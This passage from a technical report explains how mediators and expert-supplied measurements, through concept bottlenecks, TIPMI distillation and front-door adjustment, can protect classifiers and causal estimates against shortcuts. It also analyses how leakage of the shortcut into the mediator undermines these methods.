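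All the simulated datasets followed the graph that the method assumes, so they do not test what happens if the treatment also affects the outcome directly or the proxies reflect the hidden confounder. Xu and colleagues also applied CFDiVAE to Adult, a dataset of 48,842 people, assuming that the effect of sex on income runs through a hidden "stereotype". Their proxies included education, occupation and working hours. The estimate of 0.176 is close to an earlier estimate of 0.175 for an indirect effect through marital status, but the true effect is unknown, and it is doubtful that the proxies merely reflect a stereotype.

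### Training objectives that use only the covariates

An autoencoder can reconstruct data well and still lose information that a causal analysis needs. Cao (2026), in *When Reconstruction Is Not Enough*, proved a general version of this for representations of covariates, which are variables recorded before treatment, such as diagnoses and laboratory values. In the theorem's setting, the treatment, mediator and outcome are all measured, and the full set of covariates is enough to remove confounding. The analyst adjusts for an autoencoder's compressed version of the covariates instead of the full set, so the learned variable is a substitute for the covariates C, not for the mediator M.

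Cao calls an objective "covariate-only" if its value for a given representation depends only on the distribution of the covariates. Reconstruction accuracy is one example. Take any representation that discards some information about the covariates. Cao constructs three worlds with the same distribution of covariates:

- The discarded information has no effect on treatment, mediator or outcome, so the representation is sufficient.
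- The discarded information affects all three, and adjusting for the representation gives the wrong average outcome under treatment.
- Treatment is random, but the discarded information affects the mediator and the outcome, which gives the wrong indirect effect.

An objective that uses only the covariates gives the representation the same score in all three worlds, so we cannot tell from the score whether the discarded information matters. A representation that is safe in every world would have to keep all the information in the covariates, so it would not compress them.

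A very small loss of accuracy can come with a large bias. In Cao's simulation, the autoencoder discarded a moderately strong confounder, a diagnosis that 10% of patients had. With 1,000 patients, 95% confidence intervals for the indirect effect contained the true value 37.5% of the time. With 3,000 patients, this coverage fell to 1.5% because the intervals narrowed around the wrong value. Adding the diagnosis back as a separate variable raised coverage to 96.5%. The estimate of the total treatment effect was almost unbiased throughout, so a representation that is adequate for comparing treatments can still be useless for mediation analysis.

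The theorem does not directly cover a learned mediator, but a similar argument applies to an autoencoder trained only on the proxies. Suppose the proxies reflect two hidden variables and the autoencoder can encode only one. X might affect Y through either variable, and the proxies could have the same distribution in both cases. Training would then keep the same variable in both cases, so in one of them it would discard the mediator.

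FDVAE and CFDiVAE partly avoid this problem because their objectives use more than the proxies. But a mediator must both respond to X and affect Y. The part of FDVAE's objective that shapes M̂ leaves out X, and the corresponding part of CFDiVAE's objective leaves out Y. With too few latent dimensions, FDVAE could therefore keep a variable that affects Y but does not respond to X, and CFDiVAE could keep one that responds to X but does not affect Y.

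The knee X-rays have the same problem, since each image is a proxy for the joint space. An autoencoder trained only to reconstruct the images would probably preserve a high-contrast black box before a slight narrowing of the joint. Its reconstruction error would not show which of the two predicts osteoarthritis at another hospital.

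## Mediators supplied by experts during training

A radiologist can supply the missing information for the knee X-rays by measuring the joint space. Several methods use such measurements to train a model that later needs only the image. Researchers call this information privileged because it is available only during training.

### Concept bottleneck models

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes classifiers built in two parts. An image model π̂ predicts concepts that people have chosen, and a label model ĝ predicts the label from those concepts alone, so the output is ĝ(π̂(x)). For knee X-rays, the concepts were 10 clinical ratings of features such as joint-space narrowing and bone spurs. For photographs of 200 bird species, they were 112 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape.

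The researchers compared three ways of training the two models:

- **Independent:** each model learns from the true concepts.
- **Sequential:** the image model learns first, and the label model then learns from its predicted concepts.
- **Joint:** both models learn together, minimising a weighted sum of the errors on concepts and labels.

On the knee task, the sequential and joint versions were slightly more accurate than a standard network, and the sequential version matched it with about a quarter of the data. The bottleneck models misidentified 20% to 24% of the bird photos, compared with 17.5% for the standard network.

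Koh and colleagues explain the saving in data with a linear model that has d input dimensions and k concepts. With plenty of data, the independent bottleneck's excess error, divided by that of a standard regression, is at most

(σ_Y² k/d + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

where σ_Y² and σ_C² are the noise variances of the label and the concepts. With 10 concepts, 1,000 input dimensions and a tenth as much noise in the concepts as in the label, the ratio is at most 0.1.

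Koh and colleagues also tested a shortcut with their TravelingBirds dataset, in which each species has its own type of background in training and the test images shuffle the pairing. The standard network misidentified 62.7% of the test birds, and the bottlenecks misidentified 48% to 50%. They explain that many species share each attribute, so an attribute such as black wings appears against many backgrounds. The bottlenecks still made about twice as many errors as on the original photos, although unfamiliar backgrounds may also make the birds harder to recognise.

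This explanation depends on which concepts people choose, and Koh and colleagues do not expect an arbitrary set to help. Their concepts also need not lie on the causal path. In their hypothetical example, swelling is highly correlated with arthritis but does not cause it, and a bottleneck can still use swelling as a concept. *Do regularization methods for shortcut mitigation work as intended?* (2025) notes that bottlenecks can do worse than ordinary networks if the concepts are incomplete or contain shortcut information.

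When concepts are missing, the label model can also use the image, but then the shortcut can influence the prediction directly. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) arranges the concepts in a causal structure.

### The Mediator Bottleneck Model

Zapzalka and Makar use mediators as the concepts and call the result a Mediator Bottleneck Model. For the knees, the image model predicts the joint-space measurements and the label model predicts osteoarthritis from them. The method is for the anti-causal direction (Y → M → X). Using mediators gives the choice of concepts a causal justification, since the relation between joint space and disease should be the same at every hospital even if the relation between box and disease differs.

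However, the image model can learn a shortcut too, because the box is correlated with arthritis and therefore with narrow joints. In the earlier invented example, half the knees were arthritic, and the box was on 90% of those and 10% of the others. Suppose the joint is narrow in 75% of arthritic knees and 25% of healthy ones. Then 70% of knees with a box have a narrow joint, compared with 30% of those without. If an X-ray is too blurred to show the joint, the image model's most accurate prediction of narrowing depends on whether the box is present.

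How much this matters depends on how the label model is trained. With independent training, the label model learns that a narrow joint means a 75% chance of arthritis and a wide one 25%. A blurred image with a box produces the output "70% narrow", so the prediction is 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 60%. Without a box it is 40%. With sequential training, the label model learns that "70% narrow" goes with arthritis in 90% of cases, because that output occurs when there is a box. The predictions become 90% and 10%, the same as for a classifier that uses only the box. Independent training therefore seems safer, although it made little difference on TravelingBirds.

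Breitholtz, Matsson and Johansson (2023), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Learning Using Privileged Information*, analysed a very similar two-part predictor. They assume that the image gives no further information about the label once M is known, that P(Y | M) is the same in the training and target data, and that every value of M in the target also occurs in training. Their proof gives this bound on the squared error in the target:

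E[(ĝ(π̂(X)) − Y)²] ≤ 2 E[(ĝ(M) − Y)²] + 2L² E[‖π̂(X) − M‖²]

All averages are over the target data, and L is the maximum rate at which ĝ changes with M. Training data, reweighted to match the target's mix of mediator values, are enough to estimate the first term on the right. The second term is the image model's error on target images, which training data alone may not be enough to estimate.

Breitholtz and colleagues also collect mediators, but not labels, for images from the target domain. Without these mediators, the guarantee requires the training data to cover the target domain's images, which is implausible if the training and target images come from hospitals with different X-ray machines.

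One of their experiments shows the benefit of the extra data. They trained models to recognise people, cats, dogs and birds in indoor photos, using boxes drawn around them as privileged information, and tested the models on outdoor photos. They measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Ordinary training gave an AUC of 63.0%, training with boxes on the indoor photos gave 65.9%, and training with boxes on both indoor and outdoor photos gave 68.2%. A model trained on labelled outdoor photos reached 69.0%.

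### How TIPMI works

If the mediator is a picture of a bird without its background, the image model has to produce a whole picture. TIPMI (Teaching Invariance using Privileged Mediation Information) avoids this by using knowledge distillation, in which a "student" model learns to reproduce the predictions of a "teacher" model. Zapzalka and Makar give this algorithm:

1. Split the N training cases into K folds of equal size.
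2. For each fold k, train a teacher ĝₖ to predict Y from M, using only the other folds.
3. Use that teacher to label each case i in fold k with ŷᵢ = ĝₖ(mᵢ).
4. Combine the folds into one dataset of images and teacher labels, (xᵢ, ŷᵢ).
5. Train a student f to minimise the average of (f(xᵢ) − ŷᵢ)².

The teachers never receive the full image. The student never receives the true label and is the only model needed after training. Zapzalka and Makar matched log-odds instead of probabilities in their experiments. This makes no difference if the image determines M, and little difference for the blurred knee with a box, where the student would predict 61% instead of 60%.

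Withholding the true labels from the student is essential. *Unifying distillation and privileged information* (2015) describes a more general form of distillation, in which the student learns from both the teacher's labels and the true ones. For a clear X-ray of a wide joint with a box, the teacher gives a 25% chance of arthritis, but 75% of such knees in the training data are arthritic. A student that gives equal weight to squared errors on both kinds of label would predict 50% for this X-ray and 14% for the same joint without a box, so it would be using the shortcut again.

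The teachers' input matters just as much. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) describes another teacher-student method, in which shortcuts in the teachers' training data harm the teachers, and recommends removing the most easily identifiable ones beforehand. TIPMI's teachers can access a shortcut only if it affects M.

### What cross-fitting prevents

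Cross-fitting trains each teacher without the cases it will label, which stops it from passing memorised labels to the student. A large network trained on all the cases could memorise each knee's diagnosis and return that instead of the probability given M. The student would then learn the true labels from the images, as in ordinary training, and the box would help it do so.

With cross-fitting, the teacher's label for a knee depends on that knee only through its measurements. A poor teacher can make the student less accurate, but its errors do not contain extra information about the box. This assumes the folds are independent, so both knees of one patient should go into the same fold.

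Dao, Kamath and colleagues (2021) studied cross-fitting for ordinary distillation, where teacher and student receive the same input, in *Knowledge Distillation as Semiparametric Inference*. They constructed a problem in which an overfitted teacher keeps the student's error above a fixed level regardless of the amount of data, while cross-fitting lets the error shrink towards zero. In an experiment on tabular data, cross-fitting raised the student's AUC by up to 4 percentage points. Zapzalka and Makar found that cross-fitting helped on the bird and food-review tasks but not on the knee task, where the teacher was a small network.

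Dao and colleagues also propose a correction for teachers that underfit, which adds back part of the difference between the true label and the teacher's prediction. TIPMI omits this correction, which would do harm there by teaching the student to use the box. Among knees with the same joint space, the true label is on average higher than the teacher's prediction for those with a box and lower for those without.

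### Why the student ignores the shortcut

Zapzalka and Makar's central proposition is that the ideal teacher, g₀(M) = E[Y | M], is the best counterfactually invariant predictor, and that the ideal student, f₀(X) = E[g₀(M) | X], is also counterfactually invariant.

In the proof, the image is X = h(M, V, N), where N is noise unrelated to Y, M and V. Recoverability implies that M = π(X) for some function π, whatever the value of V.

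1. **The ideal teacher is the same in every domain.** By Bayes' theorem, P(y | m) = P(m | y) P(y) / Σ P(m | y′) P(y′), with the sum over all labels y′. The link between shortcut and label, P(V | Y), does not appear, and the other two distributions are stable by assumption.
2. **The ideal teacher is invariant.** V does not influence M, so changing V leaves both M and g₀(M) as they were.
3. **The ideal student is invariant.** Since M = π(X), f₀(X) equals g₀(π(X)). If V changes from v to v′, the image changes, but π recovers the same M from both versions. So f₀(X(v)) = g₀(M) = f₀(X(v′)).
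4. **No invariant predictor is better.** Let f be any invariant predictor and v₀ any fixed value of V. Then f(X) = f(h(M, v₀, N)), which depends only on M and N. Once M is known, N gives no information about Y, so f cannot have a smaller expected squared error than E[Y | M].

Zapzalka and Makar's own proof is shorter and uses Veitch and colleagues' lemma that an invariant predictor can depend only on the part of the input that the shortcut does not affect.

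In the knee example, the ideal student gives a wide joint a 25% chance of arthritis with or without a box. This estimate is too low for training images with a box, where the true rate is 75%. At the hospital where the box mostly appears on healthy knees, the true rate is 4%, so the estimate is too high. An invariant predictor is less accurate on the training data but avoids much larger errors elsewhere.

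### What each premise rules out

The proposition depends on four premises:

- **V does not influence M.** This must hold for the recorded measurement as well as for the joint itself. It rules out measurements that change with image quality, and cut-out birds that keep compression traces from the original photo.
- **M fully mediates the link between Y and X.** This rules out other visible signs of the disease, such as bony spurs. Only step 4 needs this premise, so the student can be invariant without it.
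- **M is recoverable from X.** This rules out blurred X-rays, tokens that cover the joint, and measurements from a physical examination that the X-ray does not reflect. Without this premise, the ideal student predicts 60% or 40% for a blurred knee, depending on the box. The proof would still work if the image determined only g₀(M), so the student need not distinguish joints that imply the same risk.
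- **P(M | Y) and P(Y) are stable across domains.** This rules out a hospital whose arthritic patients have more advanced disease, or one where arthritis is rarer. If the share of arthritic knees fell from 50% to 10%, the correct probability for a narrow joint would fall from 75% to 25%. The student would still ignore the box, but it would go on predicting 75%. If the new share is known, rescaling the odds corrects this.

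Even if all four premises hold, training may not produce the ideal student. A student can match the teacher on every training image and still fail on combinations of mediator and shortcut that never occurred in the training set.

Suppose every image of an arthritic knee has a box and no image of a healthy knee does. Some arthritic joints are wide and some healthy ones are narrow, so wide and narrow joints each appear both with and without a box, and a student has to read the joint to match the teacher. A cut-out bird, however, shows its species. If every waterbird is over water and every landbird is over land, a perfect teacher's labels match the backgrounds exactly, and a student could reproduce them without looking at the bird.

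Zapzalka and Makar say that TIPMI, unlike methods based on shortcut labels, does not need every label to occur with every shortcut. This is correct when the mediators leave the label uncertain, but when they determine the label, the data need some exceptions, such as waterbirds over land. An imperfect teacher could also supply exceptions, because if it mistakes a waterbird over water for a landbird, the student gets a "landbird" over water. Such mistakes may be one reason TIPMI improved robustness in their bird experiment, where the data had no exceptions.

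Breitholtz and colleagues' approach suggests that a new hospital could remedy this by measuring the joints on its own X-rays, without diagnosing the patients, and using the existing teachers to label the images. The student could then learn from the new hospital's combinations of joint and box.

### Why this is not front-door adjustment

TIPMI and front-door adjustment both use a mediator and leave U unmeasured, but front-door adjustment estimates P(Y | do(X = x)), whereas TIPMI estimates E[Y | M], an ordinary association. TIPMI never computes an effect of do(X) because X has no effect on Y in the anti-causal direction.

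The requirements of TIPMI and front-door adjustment conflict, because TIPMI needs the image to determine M, which violates positivity. TIPMI also cannot replace front-door adjustment in the causal direction, where U can make M and Y vary together, as the genotype did with tar and cancer.

### Expert labels or shortcut labels?

Other methods need labels for the shortcut instead of the mediator. Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021) use such labels during training in *Causally-motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, as do Veitch and colleagues. In the anti-causal direction, their penalty has to compare knees that have the same diagnosis, with and without a box, which is impossible if no healthy knee has a box.

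| Method | Extra training labels | Models to train | Models at test time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediator Bottleneck Model | M | 2 | 2 |
| TIPMI | M | K teachers and 1 student | 1 |
| Penalty on a known shortcut | V | 1 | 1 |

Shortcut labels can take very little effort to collect. A hospital's name may already be in the image file, and anyone can see a black box in an image. Measuring a joint as a mediator takes more time and skill, but the same measurements protect against every shortcut that does not affect them, including ones nobody has noticed. When the concern is a single known shortcut and the data contain enough exceptions to it, paying experts to measure a mediator would often be a waste.

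Mediator labels are sometimes inexpensive. Breitholtz and colleagues point out that people can often outline an animal without knowing its species. Koh and colleagues suggest that doctors could, at little extra cost, annotate images they already have to examine.

How much computation TIPMI saves at test time depends on the mediator. For the birds, a Mediator Bottleneck Model has to produce a cut-out and then classify it, which may take two large networks. For the knees, the label model can be a small network that takes 16 numbers as input, so removing it saves almost no computation.

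The bottleneck also shows its predicted measurements, so a radiologist can check them against the X-ray and correct them. When Koh and colleagues replaced two of their model's predicted concepts with the true values, its error in grading knees fell from more than 0.4 to about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 3. TIPMI's student gives only a diagnosis, so a radiologist cannot tell from its output whether it misread the joint or relied on the box.

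## What happens when the shortcut influences the mediator

A mediator protects against a shortcut only if the shortcut does not influence it. In practice, the measured mediator may contain information about the shortcut, which is called leakage. For example, a radiologist may record a narrower joint when the X-ray is poor, and someone cutting a bird out of a photo may include a rim of water.

The proofs behind front-door adjustment and TIPMI assume no leakage, so they do not show how much harm a small amount of leakage does. The calculations below use one simple model for estimating effects and another for prediction. They are original to this report unless a source is cited.

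### Leakage in a front-door estimate

In the causal direction, a shortcut that affects M only as part of the image does not bias the front-door estimate. The influence of a shortcut such as the background is then part of the image's effect, although a robust classifier should still not use it. Bias arises when the shortcut's hidden cause also affects M other than through the image. For example, an annotator who knows that a photo comes from a lake may judge a blurred shape to be webbed feet. The lake (U) then affects the background, the judgement of shape (M) and perhaps the label.

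A linear model shows the size of the problem:

X = U + e

M = aX + γU + noise with variance s²

Y = bM + cU + noise

U and e are independent and each have variance 1. The true effect of X on Y is ab, and γ is the strength of the leakage. In a linear model, the front-door estimate is the product of two regression coefficients:

1. **The effect of X on M.** X has variance 2 and covariance 1 with U, so regressing M on X gives a + γ/2.
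2. **The effect of M on Y.** With X held fixed, U still has variance 1/2. The remaining variance of M is γ²/2 + s², and its covariance with U is γ/2. Regressing Y on M and X therefore gives M a coefficient of b + cγ/(γ² + 2s²).

The front-door estimate is

(a + γ/2)(b + cγ/(γ² + 2s²))

while plain regression of Y on X gives

ab + (bγ + c)/2

If a, b, c and s² all equal 1, the true effect is 1 and the estimates are:

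| Leakage γ | Front-door estimate | Plain regression |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.53 | 1.75 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 2.67 | 2.50 |

Even moderate leakage removes most of the front-door estimate's advantage. At γ = 0.5, U influences M half as strongly as X does, and the front-door estimate is 53% too high. At γ = 1, the two methods are equally wrong.

When all the coefficients are positive, front-door adjustment has the smaller bias only if γ < s²/a. The threshold depends on s² because the method estimates M's effect on Y from the variation in M that X does not explain. When s² is small, most of that variation comes from U rather than from harmless noise, and the regression attributes U's effect on Y to M.

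When the input almost determines the mediator, even slight leakage can therefore badly bias the front-door estimate. With a = b = c = 1 and s² = 0.1, leakage of 0.2 gives a front-door estimate of 2.02, compared with 1.60 from plain regression. With s² = 0.001, leakage of 0.1 gives 9.8, compared with 1.55. A small s² also brings the model close to violating positivity, so the estimate would be noisy as well as biased.

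The threshold does not apply if the signs differ. With γ = −0.5 and the other values at 1, the front-door estimate is 0.58 and the plain regression estimate is 1.25, which is closer to the true effect. An analyst who suspects leakage but does not know its direction cannot tell which estimate to prefer.

### Published bias formulas

Thoemmes and Kim (2023), in *Bias and Sensitivity Analyses for Linear Front-Door Models*, derived more general formulas for variables scaled to have variance 1. Let α be the effect of X on M, β the effect of M on Y, and d any direct effect of X on Y. Hidden confounding has strength δ₁ between X and Y, δ₂ between X and M, and δ₃ between M and Y. The biases are

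Front-door: δ₂β + (α + δ₂)(δ₃ − δ₁δ₂) / (1 − (α + δ₂)²) − d

Plain regression: δ₁ + δ₂β

When d = 0, these formulas agree with the ones above after rescaling. A single leaking cause contributes to all three δ terms.

The front-door formula contains three kinds of error. The term δ₂β comes from mistaking part of U's effect on M for an effect of X. The difference δ₃ − δ₁δ₂ combines hidden confounding of M and Y with collider bias from holding X fixed. The denominator amplifies this difference. Since α + δ₂ is the correlation between X and M, the denominator approaches zero as X comes to determine M.

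The front-door bias does not depend on δ₁, the strength of the original confounding, only if δ₂ = 0. The method's main attraction is that it protects against hidden common causes of X and Y, and this protection therefore requires that X and M have no hidden common causes.

In Thoemmes and Kim's opening example, α and β are 0.3 and δ₁ is 0.25. The true effect is 0.09, which front-door adjustment recovers, while plain regression gives 0.34. With leakage of δ₂ = δ₃ = 0.1, the front-door bias becomes 0.07 and the bias of plain regression 0.28, so front-door adjustment is still much better. But if α is 0.8, the same leakage produces a front-door bias of 0.39, while the bias of plain regression remains 0.28.

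To compare the methods more broadly, Thoemmes and Kim tried nine values from −0.9 to 0.9 for every parameter and discarded impossible combinations. With every violation allowed, front-door adjustment was at least as accurate as plain regression in 27% of cases. The share rose to 67% without a direct effect, and to 90% when M and Y also had no hidden confounder of their own. These results suggest that violating full mediation is especially harmful. However, the percentages are not the chances of success in a real study, because the grid gives very strong and very weak confounding equal weight.

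Thoemmes and Kim's real example uses data from 935 Korean students to estimate the effect of confidence in mathematics (X) on a test score (Y) through hours of study (M). Plain regression gave a standardised effect of 0.297, and front-door adjustment gave 0.075. The front-door estimate lost statistical significance when they assumed confounding above about 0.2 between confidence and study, or about 0.1 between study and scores. They suggest that conscientiousness could confound both steps. A conscientious student might well be more confident, study more and score higher, so the two kinds of confounding could easily occur together.

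Measurement error in X can also let the confounder bias the estimate, because holding a noisy record of X fixed only partly blocks the back-door path from M to Y. This could matter if annotators labeled sharp original images but the dataset contains compressed copies.

### Leakage in a classifier

As an example of prediction in the anti-causal direction, let the label Y and the shortcut V each be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let them agree in 95% of training cases. A clean mediator M, which V does not influence, is Y plus standard normal noise. The best classifier using M alone predicts Y from the sign of M and is right 84% of the time, regardless of how often V agrees with Y.

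Suppose the mediator instead contains Y + kV plus the same noise. When Y and V agree, the kV term pushes M further towards the correct side of zero, and accuracy is Φ(1 + k), where Φ is the normal distribution function; when they disagree, accuracy is Φ(1 − k). In the last row of the table, the classifier receives a clean reading of Y and, as a second coordinate, V itself.

| Mediator | 95% agreement (training) | 50% agreement | 5% agreement |
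|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Leak of 0.25 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Leak of 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Leak of 1 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| V as a separate coordinate | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.35 |

The separate coordinate does the most harm because the classifier can give it any weight. The best rule for the training data predicts the sign of m + 1.47v, so V acts as a leak of strength 1.47. When the mediator is a single number, the measurement process fixes the relative weights of Y and V. Describing a joint with 16 numbers therefore gives a classifier more opportunity to isolate a shortcut than using one average width.

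Ordinary validation on held-out cases from the training hospital would lead a researcher to choose the last of these mediators, which does worst after the shift. More data would only make the researcher more confident in that choice. An L2 penalty does not help with the single-number mediators either, because shrinking their one weight leaves the cut-off at zero.

A leaky mediator can be the better choice. With a leak of 0.5, the classifier outperforms one with a clean mediator wherever Y and V agree in more than 62% of cases. If every future hospital resembles the training hospital, the leak is useful information. A clean mediator is preferable only if the correlation between Y and V is likely to weaken considerably or reverse.

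TIPMI does not protect against this kind of leakage. The teacher learns to make the best use of the leaky measurement, and a student that recovers the measurement exactly has the same accuracies as the teacher. Cross-fitting removes memorised labels, but it does not help here because the shortcut also affects the measurement of every new case.

### When the image shows the mediator imperfectly

The shortcut can also enter through the student. Suppose M is clean, but the image shows only a noisy reading of it, R = M + noise, where the noise has variance τ². The image also shows V clearly, as in the example of the blurred knee with a visible box.

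A linear student that predicts M from R and V will use both. Among cases with the same V, M still has variance 1.19 around its best linear prediction. (M has total variance 2, and its covariance with V is 0.9, so the remainder is 2 − 0.81.) Least squares then gives

weight on R = 1.19 / (1.19 + τ²)

weight on V = 0.9τ² / (1.19 + τ²)

The weight on V is therefore about 0.76τ² times the weight on R. It is zero if the image shows M exactly, or if V and Y are uncorrelated in training. The same ratio applies to a linear TIPMI student that matches log-odds, because the teacher's log-odds in this model are 2M.

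The next table shows how often the sign of the student's prediction matches the label. The last column is for a student that uses R alone.

| Noise τ² | Training | 5% agreement | R alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.72 |

As images get blurrier, the student relies more on the shortcut, which makes it appear to do better in training. Comparing its predictions with expert measurements would not reveal the problem if the images came from the same hospital. With τ² = 1, adding V lowers the student's mean squared error in predicting M from 0.67 to 0.54. After the shift, the error rises to 1.22, which is the target error in Breitholtz and colleagues' bound.

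A perfectly clean expert measurement is therefore not enough. For the knees, it would make sense to remove X-rays in which blur makes the joint hard to see, or to balance the data so that the box is equally common on healthy and arthritic knees, if both kinds occur with and without it. A model trained without the blurred images has no basis for diagnosing such images later, but if they had been kept, its confident guesses about them would have been based on the box.

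### An incomplete mediator for food reviews

Zapzalka and Makar tested one violation of their assumptions on Amazon food reviews. X is the text of a review, Y is whether the review gave at least four stars, and M is the reviewer's short summary. They made the shortcut by adding a string of letters to common words, so that "the" became "thexxxxx". They trained on 16,000 reviews and tested on 4,000, with small language models as teacher and student.

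A summary is an incomplete mediator because a long review usually contains more information about the rating than its summary does. In the training data for the hardest version of the test, the altered words also matched the rating perfectly. TIPMI did better than the other methods on most test distributions but worse on those close to the training distribution.

This is roughly what the theory predicts, because an incomplete mediator lowers accuracy but preserves invariance, and while the shortcut holds, any invariant predictor is less accurate than one that uses it.

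The test also does not fully satisfy recoverability, because a review does not determine its exact summary. The student could have used the altered words to guess whether the summary was positive, just as the linear student uses V. The better results on most distributions suggest that any such use did not cancel the benefit, but they do not show that the student ignored the words.

However, the experiment does not test leakage, because Zapzalka and Makar altered the reviews but left the summaries alone. They built their other datasets the same way, pasting in black boxes and bird backgrounds without changing the joint measurements or the cut-out birds. The shortcut therefore could not influence M in any of these datasets. In a hospital archive, the image quality that acts as the shortcut may already have affected the measurements.

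### Leakage in concept bottlenecks

Concept bottleneck models offer more direct evidence. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) points out that the usual training objective requires each internal value to predict its concept but does not prevent it from encoding other information. In principle, a value could encode the whole image and still satisfy the objective.

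In one test, a model had to tell animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photos in ten classes. The concepts were all the classes except airplanes and birds. If the bottleneck had carried only these concepts, the model should have been unsure about airplanes and birds. It classified them confidently, so information about them had passed through the bottleneck.

Almudévar and colleagues then measured how much information the internal values contained about factors that were not among the concepts. They trained one classifier to predict such a factor from the concepts alone and another from the concepts and the internal values. The table gives the improvement as a percentage of the factor's total uncertainty, averaged over factors related to the task.

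| Dataset | Standard network | Concept bottleneck | With the strongest leakage penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 33.5 | 34.7 | 11.0 |
| MPI3D (objects) | 35.0 | 28.1 | 0.0 |
| Shapes3D (rendered scenes) | 45.5 | 8.1 | 0.0 |
| CelebA (faces) | 10.7 | 11.5 | 8.0 |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8 | 3.8 | 2.4 |

On three of the five datasets, the bottleneck contained at least as much of this extra information as a standard network. It also kept information about some factors that were irrelevant to the task. On Shapes3D, where the task was to recognise shape, knowing the bottleneck's values removed 20.6% of the uncertainty about orientation.

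These figures show what a classifier could extract from the internal values, but not whether the label model used it. The researchers did not reverse a shortcut at test time, so the table does not show how much the leakage would reduce accuracy. The results still undermine the idea that routing a prediction through named concepts is enough to keep other information out.

Almudévar and colleagues' remedy, the Minimal Concept Bottleneck Model, adds a penalty when the true concept does not predict the internal value. With the strongest penalty, concept recognition accuracy fell slightly, from 92.2% to 91.8% on CelebA and from 96.5% to 95.8% on CUB. They acknowledge that removing the extra information must hurt the main task if the concepts are incomplete.

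The penalty would not solve either problem in the models above. If the recorded concept contains the shortcut, an internal value that matches the concept perfectly will contain it too. For a continuous concept, the penalty is the squared difference between the internal value and a fixed multiple of the concept. Minimising it on blurred images is the same problem as the linear student's, so the solution also puts weight on V.

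### Students of corrupted teachers

A teacher that has learned a shortcut can pass it on to its student even when nobody intended the teacher to see the shortcut. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* tests this by training models to detect a collapsed lung in chest X-rays. The teacher learns from a small, curated set of images and then guides a student that trains on a larger, biased set. Unlike a TIPMI teacher, this one receives full images, so curation is the only protection against shortcuts.

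The researchers added one of three shortcuts to the images: faint noise all over, a small square in a fixed place, or a square in a random place. They measured the gap in sensitivity, the share of true cases detected, between images where the shortcut agreed with the diagnosis and images where it did not. At a shortcut prevalence of 85% in the student's data, the gaps were:

| Shortcut | Ordinary training | Student of a clean teacher |
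|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| Fixed square | 0.74 | 0.11 |
| Random square | 0.42 | 0.06 |

They then put the shortcut into 5%, 10% or 15% of the teacher's positive images and none of its negative ones. The student performed about as well as a model trained on clean data when the shortcut was the random square, even at 15%, but noticeably worse at 5% when it was the noise or the fixed square. The researchers attribute the difference to availability, since a network can detect noise or a fixed square more easily than a square that moves.

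Although the rate was only 5%, every image with the shortcut in the teacher's data was positive, so the shortcut was rare but perfectly reliable when present. It could help with only about one image in 40, which would hardly change the teacher's measured accuracy. The shortcut was common in the student's data, so the teacher's mistake could affect many more of the labels it supplied. Leakage into a few expert measurements could do similar harm if most of those measurements came from cases with the same diagnosis.

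The study also bears on TIPMI's decision to withhold the true labels from the student, because the study's students learned from both the true labels and the teacher. When the shortcut matched the diagnosis completely and the teacher guided only the final output, the sensitivity gaps stayed between 0.42 and 0.83. Guiding five intermediate layers as well reduced them to between 0.03 and 0.38. Training on the true labels evidently pushes a student back towards the shortcut, and guiding the output alone did not prevent this.

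A teacher network's shortcuts can also affect which mediators are chosen. In *ANYBOTTLE*, Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026) build a small concept bottleneck without expert labels by repeatedly adding whichever automatically discovered concept best explains the remaining disagreement with a teacher network. They acknowledge that the bottleneck will reproduce any shortcut the teacher relies on. A person may find the shortcut more easily among a few dozen concepts than among thousands, but only if they recognise it as one.

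Stammer and colleagues also argue that their method bounds leakage because each concept is a single non-negative number. Leakage that is bounded for each concept may still lower accuracy a lot. In the ±1 model, a leak of 0.5 into a single number lowers accuracy from 0.92 to 0.70 when the correlation reverses.

### Repairing the front-door estimate with proxies

In the causal direction, an analyst can sometimes correct for leakage by measuring proxies for the confounder that causes it. The 2026 proximal method of Guo and colleagues allows one hidden variable, U, to affect X, M and Y, and others to affect only X and Y. If U were recorded, the conditional front-door formula that CFDiVAE uses would give the effect of X on Y, with U in place of the measured variables C. Because U is hidden, the method uses two proxies for it, here called Q₁ and Q₂. The proxies in CFDiVAE reflect the mediator instead.

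Suppose the genotype in the smoking example now also increases tar buildup, so the probability of tar is 0.1 + 0.6X + 0.2U. Everything else stays the same. Tar still raises the probability of cancer by 0.4, so the true effect of smoking is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Ordinary front-door adjustment gives 0.36, and a plain comparison of smokers and non-smokers gives 0.53.

Now let Q₁ and Q₂ be two genetic tests, each correct 90% of the time, with independent errors. As in Ghassami and colleagues' method, the analyst looks for a bridge function, here one in which Q₁ stands in for the genotype:

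E[Y | Q₂, X, M] = E[h₁(Q₁, M) | Q₂, X, M]

The solution is h₁ = 0.05 + 0.4M + 0.5Q₁. Q₁'s weight of 0.5 is larger than the genotype's true weight of 0.4 because it compensates for errors in the test. With the second test, we can find this weight without knowing how accurate the tests are.

A second equation removes M in the same way:

E[h₁(Q₁, M) | Q₂, X] = E[h₀(Q₁, X) | Q₂, X]

Its solution is h₀ = 0.08 + 0.24X + 0.6Q₁. Half the population test positive, so averaging over Q₁ gives cancer rates of 0.62 if everybody smoked and 0.38 if nobody did. The difference is 0.24, the true effect.

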